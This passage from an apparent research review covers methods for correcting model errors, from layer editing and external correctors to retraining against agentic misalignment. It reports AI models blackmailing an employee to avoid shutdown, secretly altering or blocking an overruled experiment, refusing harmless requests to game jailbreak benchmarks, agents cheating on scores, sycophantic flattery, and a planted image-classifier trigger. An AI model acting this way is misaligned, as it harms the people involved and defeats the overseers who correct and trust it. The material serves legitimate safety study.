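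where the columns of $K$ are keys the layer already handles. To produce $v^*$ exactly, we set

$$\Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(k^{*\top}C^{-1}k)$, where the term in parentheses measures the overlap between $k$ and $k^*$. If the overlap is zero, the output for $k$ stays the same. If it is a tenth of the overlap of $k^*$ with itself, the output changes a tenth as much as the one we meant to change. The side effects of an edit therefore depend on how much the layer's keys for different inputs overlap.

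ROME, a 2022 method from Meng and colleagues, uses this kind of update to change facts in a language model. The key represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and the new value makes the model name a different city as its location.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to shortcuts in image classifiers. The key comes from a picture that contains the misleading feature and the value from the same picture without it, so the layer learns to treat the first picture like the second. The method scores every layer by how much editing it should reduce the difference between the predictions for the two pictures, then edits the highest-scoring layer. It repeats this until the difference is small enough or overall accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount.

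One test of the method used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with an irrelevant pattern added to many training pictures of one class. Another used real skin photographs in which coloured patches appeared only next to benign lesions. The table gives accuracy on the affected class.

| Model | CIFAR-10, with pattern | CIFAR-10, without | Skin, with patch | Skin, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
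| Original | 100.0% | 94.4% | 87.5% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned on 20 cleaned pictures | 99.6% | 89.0% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Edited with cleaned pictures (20 for CIFAR-10, 10 for skin) | 94.4% | 94.3% | 62.5% | 61.0% |

On the skin photographs, the edit reduced the gap from 26 points to 1.5, and overall accuracy rose from 79% to 80%. But the model was no better at recognising benign lesions without a patch. The edit removed the advantage the model got from relying on patches, and improving its ability to judge the skin itself would take other training.

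The edit also requires someone who knows the shortcut and can remove it from a picture. For the skin photographs, the researchers did this by hand, covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the picture. Their argument that the edit preserves other behaviour depends on the model having trained on pictures with the misleading feature, so that $K$ already includes the key being changed. The argument wouldn't apply to a completely new kind of input.

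### How far an edit spreads

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a correction made with one picture carries over to variants of the same cue. They trained a classifier on pictures with a planted trigger, a small pattern that makes the model give a false label. The trigger appeared in several positions. An edit based on one picture with the trigger at the bottom right reduced the trigger's success rate there from 99.7% to 6.4%. In three other positions, the rate fell from over 99% to between 9.0% and 9.5%. All of these positions had occurred in training, so the edit may have carried over because the network already treated the trigger as the same cue in each.

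An edit should also carry over to the fact's logical consequences. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also say that the tower is in Italy and still place the Louvre in Paris. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits for these ripple effects and found that editing methods often changed the fact without changing what follows from it. This failure makes sense because the formula changes the output for one key and has no term for other facts that depend on the edited one. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

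Repeated edits can also damage a model. In 2024, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited language models one fact after another. The models gradually lost earlier edits and general abilities, then deteriorated abruptly. Side effects that are harmless after one edit can add up over hundreds, so developers who intend to keep editing a model learn little from testing it after the first edit.

### Correcting the output from outside

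A corrector that sits outside the model can't cause forgetting, because it leaves the weights alone. Suzuki, Iwashita and colleagues (2023), in *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models*, search for rules of the form "if the input belongs to group $X$, add $\delta$ to the model's score". They rate each rule by two numbers:

$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{errors corrected}}{\text{all errors of that type}}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{\text{errors corrected}}{\text{errors corrected} + \text{new errors}}.$$

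Suppose a model wrongly turns down 100 loan applicants. A rule that raises the score of everyone under 20 reverses 20 of those decisions but wrongly approves five other people. Its support is 0.2 (20 of the 100 errors are fixed) and its confidence is 0.8 (20 of the 25 changed decisions are correct). A developer can count the wrong approvals on existing data before using the rule. But the rule only affects the group it describes, and developers must be able to define that group using recorded attributes, which is easy for age but hard for a grassy background in an image.

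A corrector can also reject a doubtful answer without supplying a better one. Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, compute a score from the classifier's internal features and reject the answer if the score is below a threshold. They choose the threshold so that a share $\Delta$ of $M$ known errors fall below it. The corrector then rejects a new error from the same distribution with probability at least

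$$\max_{\varepsilon}\,(\Delta-\varepsilon)\left(1-2e^{-2M\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

With $\Delta = 0.92$ and 288 known errors, this is 81%. With $\Delta = 0.78$ and 45 errors, it is only 54%.

One test of the method used a network that sorts photographs of broken Roman pottery into five types. The network was right on about 42% of 887 test pictures. With the corrector, 69% of the accepted answers were right, but it accepted only 157 answers and rejected the other 730, so an archaeologist would still have had to sort about four fifths of the pottery. The network had given roughly 370 right answers, and the corrector accepted 108 of them.

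The guarantee also failed for two types in the test. For one, the corrector accepted 73% of the errors, although the calculated limit was 46%. Tyukin and colleagues blame the small number of errors in the test (12 and 15 for the two types). They had also built the score from the data they used to set the threshold, which the theorem doesn't allow.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

All the weight-changing remedies described so far use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on answers that someone else supplied. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead rewards the model's own successful answers, and several groups have found that it causes less forgetting than SFT.

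In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either RL or SFT to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings for each method. They then tested the model on unrelated tasks. Both methods reached similar scores on the new task, but the model's older abilities hardly changed with RL and declined much more with SFT, especially when the new task was mathematics.

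Their explanation starts from the fact that many tasks have more than one right answer. In a small experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 0.50, "8" 0.29, "0" 0.01, and all the odd digits together 0.20. The closest policy that is always right divides each even digit's probability by 0.8. Its KL divergence from the original is $\log(1/0.8)$, or 0.22. A model that learns to copy a teacher who labels every even digit "0" is also always right, but its divergence is $\log(1/0.01)$, or 4.6.

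Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under some conditions, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $\pi$ ranges over the policies that always earn the reward. RL favours this solution because it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives.

In the digit experiment, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with between 34% and 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In language models, it accounted for 71%. When the researchers gave SFT the right answers with the smallest possible divergence, it forgot even less than RL. This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm, at least in the small network. (The divergence that predicted forgetting best was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$,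 the reverse of the one in the theorem, but the theorem's version did almost as well, at 93%.)

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also credit on-policy data for RL's lower forgetting. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions, SFT gained 11.1 points but lost 38.5 on other tasks, while RL gained 14.6 and lost nothing. In most cases, RL's lower forgetting didn't depend on the KL penalty that RL often includes. SFT also forgot little if the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but using only answers from the original model was not enough.

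It is less certain that KL divergence explains forgetting in general. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship didn't always hold in their experiments, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports an RL model that kept more of its earlier skill than an SFT model even though the RL model's divergence was larger. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) suggests instead that SFT overwrites old learning because it changes the weights much more. Forgetting also depends on the teacher. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma student than in another Qwen model.

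Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting came from the training settings. On the tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's gain by 1.0 points and its forgetting of older tasks by 9.3 points. They also repeated Chen and colleagues' experiment on general knowledge and found SFT settings that matched RL's gain with almost no forgetting.

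They then compared SFT with self-distillation, a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the model given the correct demonstration. For each method, they chose the settings with the best sum of new and old scores.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss on old tasks | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
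| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT was competitive on the first two tasks, but not on the bar exam. When the researchers allowed a loss of at most 3 points there, SFT gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5. So on-policy training still has an advantage on some tasks, and it is less sensitive to the learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues had also searched over many settings, so we can't just assume they tuned carelessly. Joshi and colleagues also found that how far the weights had moved didn't distinguish runs with severe forgetting from the others, which is evidence against the explanation that large weight changes cause forgetting.

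As described earlier, RL learns nothing from a case the model always gets wrong, which limits its use for correcting a shortcut. Staying close to the old model also helps only where the old model was right, so a repair that changes as little as possible may leave the shortcut in place on inputs not included in training.

### Comparing the remedies

No one has tested all of these methods on the same errors, so the comparison below is only a rough guide. The best choice depends partly on what the user can access. A team without the original training data can't replay it, and a customer who can't change a model's weights can only correct the model from outside.

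| Remedy | Data needed besides the corrections | Reach | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on corrections alone | None | Similar cases | Often substantial |
| Full retraining with extra weight on corrections | All the old labelled data | Similar cases | Small, but slow and expensive |
| KL penalty | Old inputs, without labels | Similar cases | Moderate; also preserves old mistakes |
| In-danger replay | Access to old labelled data, of which it uses a few examples | Similar cases | Usually very small |
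| Last-layer retraining | A small set in which the shortcut fails | Errors that existing features can correct | Easy to undo |
| Editing one layer | The same input with and without the misleading cue, or a new fact | Variants of the cue; often not the consequences of a fact | Small at first, but accumulates |
| External corrector | Dozens or hundreds of known errors | Only the inputs it flags | None to the model, but may reject or reverse right answers |
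| SFT with gentler settings | Tests of old abilities | The trained task | Small on some tasks, large on others |
| On-policy training | A reward or a teacher, and for RL some successes | The trained task | Usually small |

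## Does fixing the tested cases fix the underlying error?

Most of the remedies in that comparison fix only cases similar to the corrections. Developers of language models often need corrections that apply more broadly, because the failures they catch in testing are a small sample of what could go wrong. If a model blackmails someone in a test, developers can train it on thousands of similar tests until it stops. The model may then have learned not to harm people to get its way, or it may have learned only not to blackmail anyone in situations that look like the test.

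### Harmful choices in staged dilemmas

The tests in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) led to a repair of this kind. In these staged scenarios, a language model working as an agent discovers a harmful way to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. In one, it reads emails showing that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude, sometimes blackmailed him.

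In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic tried to correct this. They considered three explanations: the safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, the model might have picked it up from training on other tasks, or the safety training might have had a gap. They favour the third because nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. The model could therefore have learned "behave well when talking to a user" instead of "behave well", since the training data contained almost no cases where the two differed.

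They think that in situations its safety training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 did harm more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, although the rate was still quite high under its own name. This resembles the elasticity that Ji and colleagues proposed, except that the model falls back because the correction didn't cover the situation, not because later training undid it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with a similar outcome, in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

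Kutasov and colleagues also point out that harmful behaviour became rarer during reinforcement learning, which they take as evidence against the first two explanations. But the run they describe used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence against the second explanation, that training on other tasks caused the harmful behaviour.

### Ten thousand near-copies of the test

The team first tried the obvious fix of training on scenarios like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had not taken the unethical option. The rate of harmful actions, averaged over three dilemmas (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), fell only from 22% to 15%.

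One likely reason is that the model already behaved correctly 78% of the time, so many of these transcripts probably produced only small gradients.

Next, the team improved the answers by generating them with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training. In one transcript generated without the instruction, an agent that assesses damaged fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system but says little about why. In another, generated with it, an agent facing an unfair performance comparison explains why falsifying the data would be wrong and decides to object through proper channels. Training on answers generated with the instruction reduced the rate to about 3%.

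| Training data | Tokens | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test with correct behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with reasons given | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies with reasons given | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of these comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. They conclude that the reasons given in the answers matter more than the actions. The model's private reasoning was switched off in this training data.

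A separate experiment suggests that reasons help but may not account for the whole effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models trained on bad behaviour with a prompt that explicitly asked for it, a technique meant to keep the behaviour from becoming the default. When the prompt appeared again, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time. The rate fell to 3.1% when the training answers came from a reasoning model and included its reasoning, and to 6.3% when they came from the same model without the reasoning. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came without any visible reasons.

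### Advice to somebody else

Even a rate of 1% on near-copies of the training data is weak evidence of how the model will behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a training set that looked quite different from the test. In this set, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, so the model has nothing at stake and takes no action. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a number, suggests faster ways to get approval, and says the decision belongs to the people who run the grid.

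To write each of these conversations, Claude drafted a prompt from a section of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave, and then revised the prompt. It answered under an instruction to follow the constitution, then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

This set of 3 million tokens matched the result from 85 million tokens of near-copies. (The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the final rate as zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%.) The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment. Training on near-copies had not reduced misbehaviour on held-out measures of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues consider such narrow training risky because it can make a model pass the test without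 making it much safer elsewhere, and developers then lose a way to notice the problem.

They see the same pattern in released models. Of these, Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had the broader training. These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke a bad behaviour, can also leave that behaviour hidden until a different kind of input brings it out.

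It is harder to say why the advice was so effective. When the team skipped revising the prompts, the rate rose only to 2%, which is within the margin of error. When they skipped rewriting the answers, it rose to 19%, nearly as high as with no further training. So asking for advice instead of facing the dilemma did little by itself. The near-copies with reasons still brought the rate down to 3% without the rewriting step, though this took ten times as many tokens.

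The two training sets therefore differ in who faces the dilemma, how Claude produced the prompts, how carefully it checked the answers, and how much data they contain. A fairer comparison would use equal amounts of both and rewrite the answers in the same way. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the broader improvement came from the unfamiliar kind of case and how much from better answers.

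### Documents and stories

If the model was falling back on pretraining, developers might also change what it falls back on. Kutasov and colleagues took a base model, which has had only pretraining, and trained it on documents that Claude had written to resemble pretraining data, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They call this synthetic document fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary chats.

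In an early experiment, 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that follow the constitution clearly reduced harmful behaviour, although nobody had asked for stories about blackmail or similar dilemmas. More than 300 million tokens of documents about the constitution, including some stories, reduced blackmail from over 60% to 25%. The best mixture, which put more emphasis on positive stories, reduced it from 65% to 19%. These rates aren't comparable with the 22% in the table, which is an average over three dilemmas for a finished model. The model still blackmails someone in about a fifth of cases, so this step alone doesn't repair it, but Anthropic follows the step with fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning.

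A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better factual recall of it also did better on open-ended questions and blackmailed less. They take this as evidence that the models had absorbed some of the content, but the smaller training sets also contained slightly different kinds of documents from the larger ones. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the training seems to have taught facts about a character called Claude.

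To see whether the improvement lasts, the team put four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. The versions trained on documents kept their advantage. But all the tasks rewarded harmlessness, so this training was unlikely to undo the improvement. Long training on programming or mathematics would be a harder test.

One of the easiest changes was to add descriptions of tools to existing safety tasks and vary their system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). The tools were never useful and the users' requests stayed the same, but behaviour in the staged dilemmas improved noticeably faster during reinforcement learning. The effect was small, but it fits the diagnosis. If every safety example is a plain chat, a model can learn to be cautious only in plain chats, and examples with tools contradict that pattern.

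### Tests from outside the training programme

All these measurements come from the developer and concern one family of errors. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic had pretrained the models in most of these experiments before it published the dilemmas, so the pretraining data could not have included them, but the models might still have recognised that a situation looked staged. Later models could also have been trained on text about the dilemmas. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of the published scenarios with several models and found no harmful actions even before trying its own remedy. It concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios.

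Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 35 new scenarios for *AM-Bench*, set in seven industries. They consider the original scenarios contrived, so theirs have no artificial time pressure, and the agent discovers the threat and the opportunity for misconduct while doing ordinary office tasks. They ran each scenario 25 times with each of ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the broader training, took almost no harmful actions in any category, while two Gemini models took them most often. This is good evidence that Sonnet 4.6's good behavior extends beyond the original dilemmas, although we can't tell from it which part of the training was responsible.

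In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures using Petri, a program in which one model invents a situation and plays the people in it while the model under test responds. In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. None of the five Claude models did this, but in 39 of their 100 runs they blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 11 of its 20 runs.

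An agent that announces its interference does less harm than one that hides it, but it still overrides the people in charge. Training a model to reason about ethics might encourage such interference, though models from other companies also interfered. Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models. Still, a model can pass 35 new dilemmas and often fail one designed to find a different weakness.

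### From one bad answer to a training set

Anthropic's repair took a team of researchers and many rounds of experiments. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) tried to automate this process, starting from a single example of bad behaviour. An agent guesses what about the question caused the failure, then varies this hypothesis by at most two changes at a time. For each version, it generates 20 questions that should provoke the failure and 20 harmless counterparts. It records which ones succeed and uses the results to choose the next hypothesis.

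In the harmful questions for sycophancy, a user wrongly rejects a correct answer, while in their counterparts a user correctly points out a mistake. The training set therefore contains counterexamples to both "always agree" and "never agree".

The agent sets aside about 10% of its hypotheses, chosen to be unlike the rest, for testing. A second agent then fine-tunes the model up to 30 times, adjusting the settings and the mixture of harmful questions, harmless questions and ordinary training data. It aims for a failure rate below 5%, with a loss of no more than one point on tests of general ability.

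The researchers tried A3 on three failures of Qwen-2.5-7B: sycophancy, political bias, and jailbreaks that combine several tricks to get around a model's refusals. A benchmark score for political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%, and general ability hardly changed. The failure rate for sycophancy fell to 5.3% on the held-out hypotheses and from 68% to 42% on an established benchmark. The two tests use different questions and scoring, but the contrast suggests that a held-out test is easier when the same agent has written both the test and the training data.

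The method was much less effective on Llama-3.1-8B. Settings that worked for Qwen reduced this model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 46% to 12%. To prevent such forgetting, the agent used ordinary examples for 85% of the training data, but the sycophancy rate then fell by only just over two points. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing safety examples into the model's general training instead of adding them afterwards.

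### Automated researchers and several benchmarks at once

A3 varies the data but always trains in the same way. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents invent their own training methods. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, tried their methods on small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters) and shared their results. They worked separately on each of ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks, sycophancy and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in a document or tool output). Each method got about 30 minutes on one processor, and the agents could not use a stronger model to write the training answers.

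For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks together. On benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the gap to perfect performance that training closes:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 60%, 60% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 42%, but the geometric mean is only 26%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero. This makes it hard to do well by exploiting the peculiarities of one test.

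According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures, and methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But some of the held-out benchmarks were similar to the training target. For power seeking, the researchers used different games from the same collection, while for prompt injection they used a new setting where the model uses tools.

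Audits with Petri, which used new scenarios each time, showed less improvement than the benchmarks. On deception, one run closed 82% of the benchmark gap. In the audits, the leading method among those tested reduced average severity from 7.5 to about 5.7 on a scale where 1 is best, a little over a quarter of the possible improvement. A mid-ranked method did just as well, so the later benchmark gains may have had little to do with deception in general. The audit score is based on the worst moment in a conversation, which partly explains the smaller improvement.

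Repairing each of the ten failures also reduced the ability to follow detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The study's checks were too weak to catch these losses, because the researchers rejected a method only if the loss was statistically clear, which at their sample sizes meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### Optimising a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues also ran a test without the variety, in which a team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark. This closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second one. On a third, the model got worse, with −11.9% of the gap closed.

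In a repeat of this experiment, eight agents worked on each of three jailbreak benchmarks. The typical agent closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks, respectively. The average change was close to zero on the tests that each winning method had not been optimised for.

Some of the apparent progress came from models refusing more requests of every kind. On a benchmark made only of harmful requests, a model that refuses anything suspicious scores as well as one that follows the intended rule. Harmless requests with similar wording are the counterexamples that distinguish the two. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. The worst model across these experiments answered only 6% of harmless prompts.

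More than half of the agents' 1,601 methods guarded against such shortcuts by using pairs of examples that differed only in the feature of interest. For deception, one method put a false statement in some prompts and a true one in otherwise identical prompts, so the model had to judge whether the statement was true rather than always contradict it. Such pairs can still teach a new shortcut, as some of the edited inference examples did.

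In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. That is striking for so little data, but the search optimised directly for this audit, while the 72% came from Anthropic's full training. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of their repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

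### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. But the people had at most eight hours for each idea and couldn't run experiments or revise their proposals, while the agents received a score after every attempt. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates a method's true performance.

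In Anthropic's summary, the automated researchers averaged 85% on deception, counting the best method from each run, while six human proposals averaged 20%. The summary also gives a fairer comparison, in which the best automated method did only 20% better than the best human one. Both of these methods centered on training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure. Chen and colleagues see the agents as a source of promising methods that people can refine, and don't claim a direct contest.

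### Could automated repairs share a blind spot?

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated safety research could produce convincing but wrong conclusions even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone. The argument concerns tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether a set of test results shows that a more advanced model is safe. Training an agent to satisfy human reviewers removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make kinds of mistakes that people don't expect.

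The errors can also be correlated, because copies of a model share weights and training data. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 5% chance that it is false and misleads every study, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. A reviewer who reads the studies separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

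Chen and colleagues reply that their task is safer to automate because a benchmark score, rather than a fallible person's judgment, determines whether a repair works. This is a good argument when the benchmark has clear right answers. But language models grade some of the other benchmarks, and somebody still has to decide whether the chosen benchmarks represent deception or sycophancy in real use. Claude models also proposed the methods, checked the code, and conducted and judged the Petri audits, so a systematic error common to Claude models could go undetected at every stage.

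A monitor found that agents tried to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In most of these, they reran the same method, hoping for a better score by chance. In others, they copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8 and relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it might have missed cheating by agents that didn't write down their intentions.

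### Training on edge cases before they occur

The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training a model on important decisions before it has failed at them. It compares this with teaching a network to recognise forks. If all the forks in the training pictures have three to five tines, a fork with two or six is unfamiliar in one crucial respect, however varied the angles and lighting. The remedy is to decide beforehand how the network should classify such edge cases and include them in the training set.

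For a language model, the essay suggests examples of decisions that rarely come up in ordinary chats. A user might argue that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. The model might encounter a persuasive argument that its real goal is not the one it was given, or an opportunity to steer people towards a world most of them would prefer. Developers should also vary features that should not matter, such as the setting, length and details of the request. According to the essay, the added burden should be modest because such examples need only be a small part of training.

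Anthropic's experiment with adding unused tools gives some support for varying the setting. The evidence for training on the feared decisions themselves is weaker. Anthropic's near-copies showed exactly such a decision, and they changed behaviour mainly in situations they resembled. The essay proposes a broader approach that covers many kinds of decision in many settings, but nobody has yet compared the two approaches on decisions that neither had covered.

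The essay acknowledges that if most of a model's training rewards the pursuit of power, a few examples in which the model concludes that it is only a helpful assistant amount to a lie, which a model that reasons well might eventually detect. The essay also doesn't claim to solve mesa-optimisation, where training produces a model whose own objective differs from the one its developers were training for.

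Once developers train a model on a decision, they also can no longer use that decision as a held-out test. After Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic stopped training its released models on near-copies of the staged dilemmas, which let it keep using the dilemmas to check whether its other training had generalised.

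## What happened when deployed systems were corrected?

The evidence for Claude's repaired behaviour in staged dilemmas came from designed tests. After a developer corrects a system already in use, the system meets cases nobody chose, and the developer can see whether the error comes back. It is rarely possible to tell which part of the correction worked, because a company in a hurry to stop a problem changes several things at once and seldom keeps an uncorrected version running for comparison.

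### GPT-4o's flattery of users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The last stage of training for these models is reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

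An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the two signals have equal weight, the honest answer scores 0.8 and the flattering one 0.45. If the main signal's weight falls to 0.2, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to strengthen flattery. The order reverses at a weight of about 0.23, so near that point a slight change in the weights can change which answer training favors.

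OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The model did well on the other behaviour tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to please users would do well on all of these, so the trial was prone to miss much the same problem as the new reward, just as validation data often contain the same shortcut as the training data. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

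The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A rollback needs no counterexamples, because it restores the parameters from before the update. But it also discards any improvements from the update, and it can't fix faults the older version already had. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the older version may well have had a milder form of the same fault. The company describes that version's answers as more balanced but gives no measurements. The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the increase in flattery. To find out which change in the update was responsible, OpenAI would have to train versions that each left one change out.

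OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. The company published both posts within days of the rollback, too early to report whether any of these changes had worked.

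### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers approaching a school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. Cameras on the Austin school district's buses record vehicles that don't. In autumn 2025, the district wrote that it had documented 19 violations by Waymo's driverless cars. The recordings are an unusually good check on whether a repair worked, because the district collects them and its police decide which ones count as violations.

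Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The software has features that keep a car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and drove on while the stop arm was still out. Although a car should get out of the way of a bus that is trying to move, it should wait when the bus has stopped to let children on.

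The filing doesn't specify which tests the August release had passed. According to the filing, the features had existed before without causing this behaviour. Testing them with the old prediction method would therefore have missed the error, which appeared only when they were combined with the new method. Similarly, each change in GPT-4o's update had looked good by itself.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo doesn't say whether this involved retraining a model or only changing a hand-written priority, so the case is evidence about repairs in general more than about training on counterexamples. When Waymo announced the recall, it said the fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend its service during school travel times,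 according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

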